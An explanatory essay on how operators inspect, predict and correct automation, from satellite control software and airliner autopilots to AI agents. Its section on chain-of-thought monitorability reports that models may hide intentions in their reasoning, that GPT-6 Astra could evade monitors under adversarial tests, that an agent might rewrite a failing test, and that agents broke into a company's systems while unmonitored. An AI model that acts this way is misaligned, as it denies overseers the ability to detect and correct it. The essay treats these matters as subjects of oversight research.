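When a program's model of the work disagrees with an operator's actions, people can find out which was wrong only if they can examine the program's reasoning. Inspectability has to cover reasons as well as activity, because operators can see in detail what a system is doing and still be unable to explain it. *Spacecraft control center automation using the generic inferential executor (GENIE)* describes animated graphics that illustrated the progress of each pass. But Mitchell reports that when controllers watched Genie run into trouble, they could rarely work out the cause.

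### What a display has to show

An operator deciding whether to intervene needs to know what the system is doing, why, what it will do next, and how reliable it is under the present conditions. Suppose a satellite controller sees the automation resending a command. To judge whether this is sensible, the controller has to know that the satellite received fewer commands than the ground station sent. Deciding whether to wait requires knowing if the program will try again or abandon the pass. The controller also needs to know if the count of received commands is often wrong early in a contact, because the program may then be responding to a fault that does not exist.

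*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) arranges this kind of information in three levels. The paper was written for the US Army and deals mainly with unmanned vehicles. It adapts Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together, and project what will happen next. The transparency model lists what a machine has to show so that its operator can do the same for the machine's own behavior.

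| Level | What the display shows | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | What it is doing and what it intends to do next |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it considered when planning | Why it chose this action |
| 3 | Predicted consequences, the likelihood of success, and uncertainty | What is likely to follow, and how far to trust the prediction |

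The operator does not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an urgent situation the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. The crew of the ATR-72 that crashed near Chicago lacked first-level information about their autopilot. A display of how hard the autopilot was working would have helped them more than an explanation of how it worked.

Reliability fits the model least well. Level 3 includes the system's own estimate of its chances of success, but a brittle system may give its highest estimates where its designers' assumptions no longer hold. Operators can check these estimates against the system's track record. Chen and colleagues cite a proposal by John Lee that operators should be able to see a system's purpose, process and performance, along with the history of all three. For example, the operator of an unmanned vehicle should know that the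 vehicle tends to be unreliable in a certain kind of terrain but can still mark threats accurately with a laser pointer.

### The AutoPass evaluation

Mitchell's group built AutoPass to do the same job as Genie on the SAMPEX satellite and to make its failures easier for operators to understand. It uses the operator function model to carry out controllers' activities, including troubleshooting. The group's software can display the activity, the method used to carry it out, and the information needed to start or end it.

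Genie's script also imitated operators, but Mitchell argues that such scripts leave out the flexibility with which operators actually work, and that this makes systems brittle. This omission probably also makes them harder to inspect. If a script has no condition for an unusual event, the program has no explanation to display when that event occurs.

Eight certified SAMPEX controllers took part in the evaluation. Each watched four automatically controlled passes under Genie and AutoPass, though the NASA report is unclear about whether this was four in total or four with each system. The experimenter told them they were reviewing the results of lights-out control in a replay of passes that might have taken place over the past weekend.

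In each pass, the automation encountered events outside the normal routine. The experimenter paused the replay at each one and asked the controller to describe the situation and explain why it was happening. The controller also had to judge whether the automation was working correctly and, where relevant, suggest a fix.

With AutoPass, controllers were much more likely to be able to explain what had gone wrong and why the software had behaved as it did. They were also much more likely to suggest a change to the software that would prevent the same failure. Mitchell calls these data "initial" and gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unclear. Mitchell, Thurman and colleagues (2000), in *OFMspert I*, present the evaluation again as part of a completed project.

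The method has two strengths. It tested whether controllers could explain a failure, which is better evidence of inspectability than whether they liked the display. NASA was already using Genie on SAMPEX, so any effect of familiarity should have favored Genie.

But the comparison may not have been equal in other ways. AutoPass tries to work around an initial failure, so the problems left at its pauses may have been easier to explain than Genie's. The two systems differed both in how they represented the work and in what they displayed, and the evaluation cannot separate the effects of these differences. The group was also testing its own system against the one it had criticized.

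A paused replay also gives the controller time to think. This suits someone investigating on Monday why a weekend pass failed, but a controller taking over during a live pass has only minutes. The report gives no separate result for the question of whether the automation was working correctly. An operator usually has to answer that question first, because someone who does not suspect a failure has no reason to look for its cause.

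### Transparency and appropriate trust

Chen and colleagues state that if a system is unreliable and its display makes this clear, people should trust the system less. Their aim is calibrated trust, which matches the system's actual reliability. They therefore classify an operator's decisions by whether the system's advice was right and whether the operator followed it.

Accepting correct advice is proper use, while rejecting it is disuse. Accepting wrong advice is misuse, and rejecting it in favor of the right action is proper disuse. An operator may also recognize that the advice is wrong but replace it with another wrong action. A display that only warns of unreliability may reduce misuse but still leave operators in this position, because they know not to follow the system but don't know what to do instead.

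Chen and colleagues also separate reliance from compliance, in a way they describe as somewhat novel. Reliance is high when the operator consults few sources besides the machine, and compliance is high when the operator carries out what the machine suggests. Someone who checks intelligence reports and then adopts the machine's plan has low reliance but high compliance. This person is much more able to notice a mistake than someone who adopts the same plan without consulting anything else.

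*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* tested displays based on the model. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle through a computer interface, and the software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. The experiment compared three levels of transparency. Each participant used all three, so differences between people could not be mistaken for differences between displays.

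*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports on two studies of interfaces based on the same model. Transparency improved operators' performance and helped them calibrate their trust. Trust rose as the interfaces became more transparent, but did not rise further when they also showed uncertainty. Calibrated trust would level off in this way if the uncertainty gave operators good reason to be careful. The result does not show that each operator trusted the right recommendations, because average trust can stay level while individual decisions get better or worse.

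People may also dislike a display that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) describes tests of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, including a focus group and an experiment. When the interface showed uncertainty, its usability appeared to decrease, but operators performed better and relied more on key parts of it. Designers who removed the uncertainty because of the usability scores would have removed something that helped. Similarly, all eight operators preferred IMaC, the Georgia Tech interface, but their preference does not by itself show that it helped them.

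### When more information fails to help

Each added item of information takes time to read and interpret. Chen and colleagues expect an operator's workload to increase with more information, and suggest that software do part of the work by calculating the chances of success. Designers can also replace text with visual features that people perceive quickly. In one design Chen and colleagues describe, the size and opacity of an icon represent a vehicle's capabilities and the time it needs to reach a target. The operator can compare several vehicles without reading a table, but first has to learn what the sizes and opacity levels mean.

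An explanation can also fail by making wrong advice more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. The systems they studied were much simpler than current language models, but the result is still a good reason not to treat people's agreement with a machine as evidence that they understand it.

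Suppose a planning program gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct. Without explanations, an operator accepts 60 of the correct ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The operator has made the right decision 72 times, accepting 60 correct recommendations and rejecting 12 wrong ones. With explanations, the same operator accepts 70 of the correct recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones. The operator now accepts 88% of the recommendations instead of 68%, but still makes the right decision only 72 times. If accepting a wrong plan does more harm than rejecting a correct one, the explanations have made the outcome worse.

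An explanation can give reasons for a recommendation without giving the user a way to test it. A satellite controller who reads "the command did not arrive" can only accept or reject that statement. If the display also shows the two command counts and when the satellite last updated them, the controller can check the conclusion and may notice that one count is out of date.

Information is most useful when it bears on the decision the operator has to make. The SAMPEX control center kept records of past anomalies on paper, filed by date in a separate room, so newer controllers often treated an old problem as a new one. Mitchell's group built GT-FIXIT, a program that stored these records as cases and retrieved those that resembled the current situation.

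The group tested GT-FIXIT with eight pairs, each made up of a certified controller and a person working for the experimenters. Every pair worked through eight simulated scenarios, half with GT-FIXIT and half with the conventional tools. Mitchell reports that the controllers detected and identified problems significantly faster with GT-FIXIT, and that their diagnoses and responses were significantly more accurate. The program gave them more information than they had before, but it selected what to show. The faults were repeats or variants of recorded ones, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the program retrieved a case that looked similar but had a different cause.

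### Why a language model's stated reasons are weaker evidence

AI agents also produce a chain of thought, which is text that a language model writes while working towards an answer or an action. It looks like a record of the agent's reasoning. For example, an agent repairing a program might write that a test failed because a file was missing, that it should check the folder, and that it will then create the file. A chain of thought is much easier to read than a list of rules, and it seems to provide just what Genie's displays lacked.

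A rule trace in AutoPass is more directly connected to what the program does. For example, a difference between the command counts starts the troubleshooting, so when the display lists that difference as the reason, it shows the actual cause. An operator can check the counts, and a programmer can change the condition and see the behavior change. The trace shows which rule the program followed, but not whether the rule is a good one or the counts are accurate.

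A sentence in a language model's chain of thought need not correspond to a rule that the model followed. The same neural network writes the sentence and chooses the action, but the sentence may not accurately explain the action. For example, the model may reach an answer through internal computation and then write a plausible justification for it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the computation that the model performed.

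Monitorability is a less demanding property. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior. Suppose an agent makes a failing test pass by rewriting the test instead of repairing the program. A monitor can catch this if the agent writes that it will change the test, even if the text leaves out most of the computation behind the decision. But if the agent writes only about improving the program, the text could be useless to a monitor even though it is fluent and relevant.

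*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions that must hold before monitoring a model's chain of thought is useful. The comparison with AutoPass in the table is an interpretation.

| Condition | AutoPass | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists in a visible form, and complex work depends on it | The program's conditions and activities determine what it does | Depends on the task and the model's architecture |
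| People can read it | It uses activities that controllers know from their own work | Usually, though the text can drift away from ordinary language |
| It matches the computation | It does so by construction | The text may be a later justification or may conceal information |
| A monitor catches harmful behavior | Controllers could often explain failures in a replay | Depends on the monitor, and on whether the model evades it |
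| It adds something to watching actions alone | Controllers explained failures better than with Genie | Developers have to measure the difference |

The first condition holds when a model cannot do a task without writing down intermediate steps. A model can do a limited amount of computation in a single forward pass (one run through the layers of its network). If a task needs more, the model has to write down a partial result and continue from there, so the text is part of the computation. When the model can do a task without the text, the text need not reflect how it reached its answer.

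Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, measured how much models can do without writing anything down. They tested models on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks and reported how long a person would need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5, this was just over three minutes. The figure for the best models had doubled roughly every year for six years, and the median forecast exceeds 25 minutes by 2030, though with substantial uncertainty. Without writing anything down, GPT-5.5 could also solve about half the time tasks that took an older model, o3-mini, more than 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of written reasoning.

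Agents often do work that would take a person hours, so they probably still need to write down much of their planning. But a harmful decision, such as skipping a check or rewriting a test, can take little thought, and a model may be able to make it without leaving any sign in what it writes.

Training can make a model's chain of thought an even less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalize certain content in the chain of thought, a model may learn to hide its intentions without changing its behavior. Training a model to write reasoning that operators find reassuring would carry the same risk. AutoPass had no comparable problem because no part of it was optimized to look good to people reading its trace.

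### The decrease in GPT-6 Astra

Until recently the measurements were fairly encouraging. An OpenAI study, summarized by the firm Winsome Marketing, used 13 evaluations to test how well monitors could predict a model's behavior from its reasoning. It found frontier models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and monitoring their reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring their actions alone. Monitoring generally worked better when models reasoned for longer. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers had also joined a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

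In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding significantly lower monitorability than in GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Shorter output is therefore unlikely to be the only reason Astra is harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman add that, according to OpenAI, the range of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

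OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of the model under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which testers tried to make it evade monitoring. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

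These findings are compatible because how often a model misbehaves is separate from how easily a monitor can detect it. A model that rarely misbehaves is safer to use. But when a less monitorable model does misbehave, its operator is less likely to find out from its reasoning, and a low measured rate of misbehavior is harder to trust if it was measured by reading that reasoning.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra's score for chain-of-thought controllability rose to 60.9%, from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes this as an improvement. It may be one for users who want reasoning in a certain format, but it is a concern for anyone monitoring the model, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request is better able to leave something out.

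The cause is less certain. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a looped transformer, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so reason more before it writes anything. Forkast presents a similar description as fact, but Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. Several safety experts in Fortune's report were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

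Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models similar to those about Astra. Google DeepMind has called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", but describes its reasoning as still legible and informative. Each company relies mostly on its own private tests, so it is hard to tell whose models are easiest to monitor. Davies and Bearman audited the three companies' disclosures and found that none covered all five indicators they recommend, though each indicator was reported by at least one company.

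### What the operator of an AI agent can see

Developers can run these tests on a model's full reasoning, but the people who use its agents often cannot see that reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI gave users of its reasoning models a summary and a token count, but not the original text. Anthropic offered the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, and some of its most capable models showed nothing by default.

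Companies have some good reasons to show a summary of an agent's reasoning instead of the raw text. Davies and Bearman note that competitors could use the raw text to train their own models, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. But an operator who reads a summary must trust that the original reasoning reflects the agent's actual computation, and also that the summary preserves anything suspicious in it.

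Operators therefore need a record of the agent's actions that does not depend on the agent's own account. The software through which an agent works can log the files it changed, the commands it ran and the messages it sent. This log corresponds to the first level of the transparency model and is stronger evidence than stated reasoning if the agent cannot alter it. The chain of thought is still worth monitoring while it remains informative, because the log may not explain why the agent acted and reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out.

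A person or program also has to monitor the system. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity, but the monitoring was not running at the time.

An operator display should separate the agent's actions from its stated reasons, so that nobody mistakes a fluent explanation for a record of what happened. Where possible, it should also link each reason to evidence the operator can check. If an agent says it edited a file because a test failed, the display can show the test's original output beside the edit. The operator can then confirm that the test failed and that the edit addresses the failure, much as a controller can compare the two command counts behind an AutoPass decision.

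## Predictability: behaviour the operator can anticipate

A log shows an operator what an agent has already done, but to prevent a mistake, the operator also has to anticipate what the agent will do next. A system is predictable when its behavior matches the operator's mental model, which is their working idea of how it responds to commands and events. Predictability therefore depends on the operator as well as the system. For example, an autopilot can be predictable to the engineer who designed it but confusing to the pilot who flies with it.

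Even a deterministic machine, which always responds the same way to the same conditions, can surprise its operator. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner that did not start its descent at the point shown on its display. Air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not entered the new cruising altitude in the flight computer. The airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out the problem and started the descent. The aircraft then descended at 6,000 feet a minute as the computer returned it to the planned path. The computer had followed its rules throughout, but the crew did not know that the start of the descent depended on the cruising altitude they had entered.

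An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect. Woods and Sarter found that these surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. Designers can therefore make a system more predictable by changing its rules or its display, and trainers can do so by correcting the operator's mental model.

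### Pilots and cockpit modes

Mode confusion occurs when an operator acts on the rules of one mode while the system is in another. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. According to Rudisill, in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, the autopilot's display read "3.3". In the mode that crews typically used, this meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet a minute. But the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, in which it meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute.

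Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether pilots would notice this kind of error. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated approaches in the descent-angle mode, and during one approach an experimenter triggered vertical speed mode instead. Ten did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path. They were monitoring the approach on two sets of displays.

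Sarter and Woods studied the wider problem in three ways, all with the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which navigates and can control the aircraft's path. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Of the pilots who replied, 45% agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand. Among the 104 who had not flown a computerized cockpit before, 54% agreed, compared with 11% of the 19 who had. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more willing to reply, so the percentages could be too high for the whole airline.

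The pilots' descriptions are more useful than the percentages. The modes that control climb and descent produced the most reports, including 25 from pilots who could not visualize the path the computer had calculated. Another 28 reports concerned modes that changed without a command. Some pilots reduced their cruising speed without knowing that the computer would not carry the new speed over to the descent, so the aircraft sped up when the descent began.

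In the second study, Sarter observed ten crews in 15 training sessions as they moved to the 737-300. The crews learned routine operations quickly, but in the last sessions many still had trouble understanding how the system's parts worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle did in a normal takeoff but be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

The third study was an experiment in which 20 pilots each flew a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced, with an average of about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods built the flight around problems from the first two studies and asked the pilots what they expected the system to do.

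| Situation | What the pilots knew |
|---|---|
| Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 of 20 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Predicting the main mode indications during takeoff | 5 of 20 expected both |
| Leaving approach mode after it has locked on to the runway's signals | 7 of 20 knew no way to do it, and 3 knew all three ways |
| Losing the signal that guides the descent below 1,500 feet | 15% knew the consequences |

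The aborted takeoff shows how a gap in a mental model can become dangerous. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle continues to set takeoff thrust. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers will move forward again. Above 64 knots, the pilot can just move the levers, so the familiar procedure works during only part of the takeoff.

Sarter and Woods also simulated the loss of the guidance signal. Some pilots were looking directly at the display and still took several minutes to notice that the indications had disappeared, so removing a symbol is a poor way to alert an operator to a change.

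Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The experimenters chose the other situations because they expected pilots to have trouble with them, so the results do not show how often pilots are surprised on an ordinary flight. But they do show gaps in pilots' knowledge that a survey could miss, because pilots may not be aware of them. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

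Experienced pilots also gave up some automation when they were busy. When they had to intercept a radio course at low altitude, 93% chose a simple mode that they could set directly on the control panel, while 83% of the trainees preferred the more automated mode. During an unplanned descent from high altitude, when there was more time, 79% of the experienced pilots used the more automated mode. The simple modes are easier to predict because they usually act only on a direct command. They also require less typing, so predictability may not be the only reason the pilots chose them.

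### Checking a machine against the user's model

Surveys and simulator studies find surprises in systems already built, but Degani and Heymann (2002) described a check that designers can make earlier. Designers write down the machine and the user's model of it as two state machines, listing the states in each and the events that lead from one state to another. They then run the two together and look for combined states in which the user expects one mode and the machine is in another.

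Rushby (2002) applied a similar method in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* to an incident from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews. An MD-88 captain had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to a capture mode, which levels an aircraft off smoothly. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel to climb at about 4,000 feet a minute. This took the autopilot out of capture mode and left it with no altitude at which to stop. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

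His explanation was wrong. The altitude limit had been on, but the autopilot switched it off on entering capture mode. If nobody had corrected him, he might have learned to check the setting more carefully before a climb, but that would not have prevented the same surprise.

A small version of this autopilot is enough to find the fault by hand. It has four states: a free climb with no limit, a limited climb, capture and hold. Its rules are:

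- Setting an altitude limit changes a free climb to a limited climb.
- When the aircraft comes near the limit, the autopilot enters capture and cancels the limit.
- When the aircraft reaches the selected altitude in capture, the autopilot enters hold.
- Selecting a climb mode during capture or hold starts a free climb. During a limited climb, it changes only how the aircraft climbs.

The pilot's model has no capture state. In this model, a limited climb continues until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude and holds it, and selecting a climb mode on the way does not remove the limit. The pilot sets a limit only when they believe they are in a free climb. Starting with both in a free climb, the following combined states can occur:

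| State | Autopilot | Pilot's model | Do they agree? | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free climb | Free climb | Yes | Setting a limit leads to state 2 |
| 2 | Limited climb | Limited climb | Yes | Coming near the limit leads to state 3 |
| 3 | Capture | Limited climb | Yes, because both lead to level flight at the selected altitude | Reaching the altitude leads to state 4, and selecting a climb mode leads to state 5 |
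| 4 | Hold | Hold | Yes | Selecting a climb mode leads to state 1 |
| 5 | Free climb | Limited climb | No | Reaching the altitude leads to state 6 |
| 6 | Free climb | Hold | No | Selecting a climb mode leads to state 1 |

Four autopilot states and three states in the pilot's model could form twelve combinations, but the rules allow only these six. The pilot doesn't need to know about capture to stay safe, as long as nobody touches the climb controls during it. The fault appears when the pilot selects a climb mode in state 3. The autopilot then climbs without a limit, while the pilot still expects it to stop. In state 6, the aircraft has passed the selected altitude and may be entering airspace assigned to another aircraft.

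A simpler rule, keeping the limit on until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, removes the fault. Selecting a climb mode during capture then returns the autopilot to a limited climb, so state 3 leads back to state 2, and states 5 and 6 can no longer occur. Leveson and Palmer had proposed this kind of repair after analyzing the autopilot by hand. They warned that it might need a further adjustment, because the autopilot could switch rapidly between modes while the aircraft was still close to its limit.

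Designers could instead keep the original rule and add a light that is on whenever the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude. When the pilot selects a climb mode during capture, the light goes out. A pilot who checks the light after every action knows that the limit is gone, so the combined state is 1 instead of 5. The MD-88 captain acted too quickly for a warning about capture mode to have stopped him. But the aircraft had somewhat less than 1,000 feet left to climb, so with this light he would have had roughly 15 seconds to set the limit again after it went out.

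Unlike the light, the simpler rule protects a pilot who is not looking. Manufacturers have used both kinds of remedy. After the Strasbourg accident, the manufacturer redesigned the display panel. After an A330 crashed at Toulouse in 1994, it changed a mode's rules to limit how far the autopilot could raise the nose. Rudisill reports that the autopilot had entered this mode without a command from the crew.

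### What the check assumes about the user

A computer can run the check on systems far too large to work through by hand. Rushby used a program called Murφ, which tries every possible sequence of events, and it found the MD-88 fault in about a quarter of a second. When he added Leveson and Palmer's repair, the program found a new mismatch. Pressing the altitude-hold button during a limited climb now cancelled the limit, but in the pilot's model the limit stayed on.

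After Rushby corrected this, the program found that a pilot could press the limit button during capture and believe the limit was off, but the aircraft would still level off. He then made the autopilot ignore that button during capture. The program explored the seven states that remained and found no further mismatches. A repair that looks right can therefore introduce another surprise, and a quick, complete check makes it practical to test each change.

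The check is only as good as its model of the user. Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby suggests building a plausible one from training materials or with the help of human-factors specialists. Such a model may assume that pilots know more than they do. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment had serious gaps in their knowledge even though they had completed or nearly completed their training. Designers can repeat the check with a simpler model that leaves out rarely used functions, or with the model that pilots bring from another aircraft.

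The basic check also assumes that users remember which state they believe the system is in. Rushby relaxed this assumption by adding an event that made the pilot misremember whether the limit was on. In the repaired autopilot, a light showing the limit's status solved the problem, as long as the pilot looked at it before every action. But the check does not test whether a busy pilot would look. Rushby acknowledges that his method cannot detect problems caused by excessive demands on attention or by difficulty recalling the right mental model.

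He also built his model to demonstrate the method and did not know whether it accurately represented the real autopilot. A check that finds no mismatch shows that one description of the machine agrees with one description of its user. The check is more convincing when it finds a fault, because designers can run the sequence of events in a simulator and see whether it surprises real pilots.

The number of states in the simplest adequate model of a system measures the system's complexity. If that model has many states, operators will probably struggle to keep track of the system. Designers can use this measure to compare alternatives before spending money on training.

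### Systems whose behavior nobody can list

Nobody can list in advance every instruction, web page and error message an AI agent will encounter, or how it will respond to each. Designers can still check the software around the language model, because the interface may have only a few states, such as planning, running, paused and waiting for the user. Checking these states could reveal that a user believes the agent has paused when it is still running, but not which website the agent will choose or how it will interpret an ambiguous request.

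An operator needs a rule of thumb for when the system is likely to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that people work better with an AI system whose errors follow a simple, consistent pattern. This should still hold for current agents, because a person can learn a simple pattern from experience and use it to decide when to check the system's work.

A program with predictable mistakes can produce better results than a more accurate one, because the operator knows where to check. Suppose a program reads 1,000 forms and makes 100 mistakes, all of them on the 100 handwritten forms. An operator who knows this can check those 100 forms and correct every mistake. If the same number of mistakes were scattered at random, checking 100 forms would catch only about ten. A more accurate program with 50 random mistakes would still leave about 45 uncorrected after the same amount of checking.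 However, an update could change where the mistakes occur, and the operator would then be checking the wrong forms.

An agent may also behave differently when a user repeats the same task. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, and an early difference can lead to a different series of actions. The websites and files the agent uses may have changed too. An average success rate does not show this variation. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts might always complete the same eight tasks out of ten and always fail the other two, in which case its operator could learn which tasks to delegate.

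Another agent with the same average might succeed at each of the ten tasks 80% of the time. If its attempts were independent, its chance of completing a given task correctly on eight consecutive days would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The operator could predict little about the following week from a single successful trial.

Developers can measure consistency by running each task several times from the same starting point and reporting the share of tasks on which every run succeeds. They should also compare the agent's actions, because runs with the same result can have different side effects. For example, an agent might repair a program by changing one line in one run and replacing a whole file in another. Both versions may pass the tests, but the second would surprise an operator who expected a small edit.

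If an agent is perfectly consistent, what the operator learns from one run will apply to the next. Consistency alone does not make the agent predictable to someone who has never used it, just as the MD-88 autopilot's fixed rules did not help the captain.

### Agreeing on a plan before the agent acts

An operator who cannot predict an agent's behaviour from experience can ask what it intends to do. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that can browse the web, run code, and read and write files. At the start of every task, the agent asks a question if the request seems unclear, then writes a plan as steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and the agent does not begin until the user accepts the plan.

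For example, a user might ask the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger, and changes the plan. The request was clear, but the agent's plan for carrying it out differed from the user's. The preview lets the user find this mismatch for one task, much as the state-machine check does for a whole autopilot. The user doesn't need a model of how the agent plans.

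Joint planning also changes the agent's behaviour, because the agent works from the plan the user has edited. Mozannar and colleagues expect this to save time, since correcting a misunderstanding before a long task usually takes less work than correcting it afterwards. Users can save a plan that worked and run it again. This should reduce variation between runs, though the agent still chooses the individual actions within each step.

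While the agent works, Magentic-UI groups the agent's actions under the steps of the plan, shows how many steps are complete, and animates the agent's next action in the browser. The user can therefore compare the agent's actions with the plan as they happen. This makes the plan more useful than a chain of thought that the user cannot check against anything. But a step such as "find a charger" can be carried out in many ways, and the agent may depart from the plan when it meets an obstacle.

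Mozannar and colleagues suggest that joint planning could let people monitor an agent less closely while it works. This is reasonable if the agent follows the plan or clearly marks each departure from it. Otherwise the plan could give users the same false confidence that pilots had when they expected an autopilot to stop at the altitude they had set.

Mozannar and colleagues present the benefits of joint planning as hypotheses. They evaluated Magentic-UI using standard tests of agents working alone, simulated users, qualitative studies with real users, and safety tests, and concluded that it could make collaboration with agents safer and more efficient. Users may succeed at a task without being able to predict the agent, because Magentic-UI also lets them interrupt it and correct its work. Researchers could test predictability more directly by stopping the agent at certain points and asking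 users what it will do next, as Sarter and Woods did with pilots. Comparing users who had seen a plan with users who had not would show how much the preview helped.

### The cost of rigid behavior

Designers could make an agent more predictable by having it follow its plan exactly, but it would then have to stop when something happens that the plan does not cover, such as a shop no longer stocking the charger. Genie's fixed script for satellite passes had a similar weakness. An agent that chooses a substitute can continue, but it may buy something the user does not want.

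Mozannar and colleagues considered letting an agent express its plan as a computer program, which could include alternatives and repeated steps, but chose ordinary sentences because users can read and edit them more easily. This made planning less flexible. A plan with a branch for every possible obstacle might predict the agent's behavior more accurately, but few users would read it before pressing "Accept".

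Magentic-UI allows the agent to ask the user for help when something goes wrong. To minimize interruptions, Mozannar and colleagues instructed it to ask only after its own attempts had failed. They arrived at this rule by using the system informally, and note that developers have no objective way to tell when an interruption is worthwhile. Trying again first is sensible for a reversible step, such as searching another page. When making a purchase, however, the agent should ask before it chooses a substitute, because it may already have spent the user's money by the time an attempt fails.

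An operator can remain in command without predicting every action. The MD-88 captain needed to know that the autopilot would level off at 5,000 feet, but not exactly how. Designers of agents can likewise fix the limits that matter to the user, such as which accounts an agent may use and how much it may spend, and enforce them in software outside the language model. The agent can then adapt its steps when a website changes, and the user can still rely on it to stay within those limits.

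## Repairability: taking over, undoing and fixing

Limits contain an agent's mistakes but do not correct them. The operator may still have to stop the system or take over, undo what it has done, and remove the cause of the mistake. A design can make one of these jobs easy and leave another impossible. For example, an email program may let its user stop a mailing with one click, but it cannot take back messages that people have already read, and stopping the mailing does not correct a faulty address list.

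The jobs also have different timescales. A driver may have seconds to take over from an automated car. Restoring a database can take hours, and finding out why a program deleted it can take days.

### Taking over in time

An operator who has come to rely on a machine has a lot to do when it suddenly fails. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists the steps: detect the failure, understand the situation and its implications, then do what is necessary to recover. For this to work, at least four conditions have to hold:

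- The operator notices the fault. On the DC-9 airliner, the wind shear warning stayed silent for seven seconds while the flaps were moving. In 1994 a DC-9 crashed at Charlotte after it met severe wind shear with its flaps in motion.
- The control is within reach, and the operator knows which one to use.
- The operator receives the system in a state from which a person can recover. The ATR-72's autopilot disengaged when the aircraft was already about to roll.
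- The machine stays off. Before a crash at Nagoya, pilots believed they had switched off a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. They pushed the nose down to continue the approach, but the aircraft kept pitching up until it stalled.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from a car that is driving itself. Nearly all the studies used simulators. In each one, the car drove itself until a warning or a hazard required the driver to act. Takeover time is the time from that moment until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

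The car needs enough distance for the driver to take over and then brake. A car at speed *v* covers *vt* during a takeover lasting time *t*, and *v*²/2*a* while braking with deceleration *a*. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres a second, when its sensors detect a stationary vehicle 200 metres ahead. It will hit the vehicle in 6 seconds if nobody acts. If the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 93 metres to stop. That leaves 107 metres, or 3.2 seconds, for the driver to take over.

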